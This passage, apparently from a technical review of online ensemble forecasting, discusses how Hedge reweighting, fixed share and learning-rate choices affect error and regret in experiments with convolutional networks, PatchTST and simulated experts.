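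On OneNet's data, updating a convolutional network online reduced error far more than reweighting the experts did. The network's average error was 145 when it was never updated after its initial training, and 2.5 with online updates. Replacing equal weights with Hedge reduced the error from 0.918 to 0.797. PatchTST gained little from updating, which reduced its error from 1.619 to 1.512. How much a system gains from adaptive weights therefore depends on how well its experts adapt by themselves.

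Those large errors also conflict with the assumption of bounded losses. Zhang and colleagues assume that the concept shifts gradually and that dividing by a large constant keeps the losses in a small range. If the largest possible loss is M, the regret bound grows by a factor of M and the tuned η shrinks by the same factor. On the electricity data, the frozen convolutional network had mean squared errors of about 540, so a learner with an η small enough to be safe for such errors would barely react to loss differences of 1. With η = 0.01 and no rescaling, one round in which two experts' losses differ by 500 changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 150. Fixed share can't prevent that jump, but it keeps every expert's weight above a minimum, which limits how long the learner needs to recover.

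Results in two of these experiments were also less sensitive to the choice of η than the bounds suggest. Chen and colleagues tried reselecting η every month from 21 values between 0.25 and 1.25, based on errors over the last 60 months. The average error was within 0.3% of the error with η fixed at 0.5. They also tried AdaHedge, the self-tuning version of Hedge, which performed poorly.

*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (Balsubramani, 2026) compares three ways of setting the learning rate η on simulated losses with eight experts and 2,000 rounds. Regret was 7.84 with a rate that falls as uncertainty accumulates, 7.99 with a rate chosen afresh in each round, and 7.80 with a fixed rate of 0.43. For losses in [0,1], the worst-case formula would have set η to only 0.09. These regrets are against the best fixed expert, so the comparison shows only that a high η can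 be harmless when the learner has no change to track.
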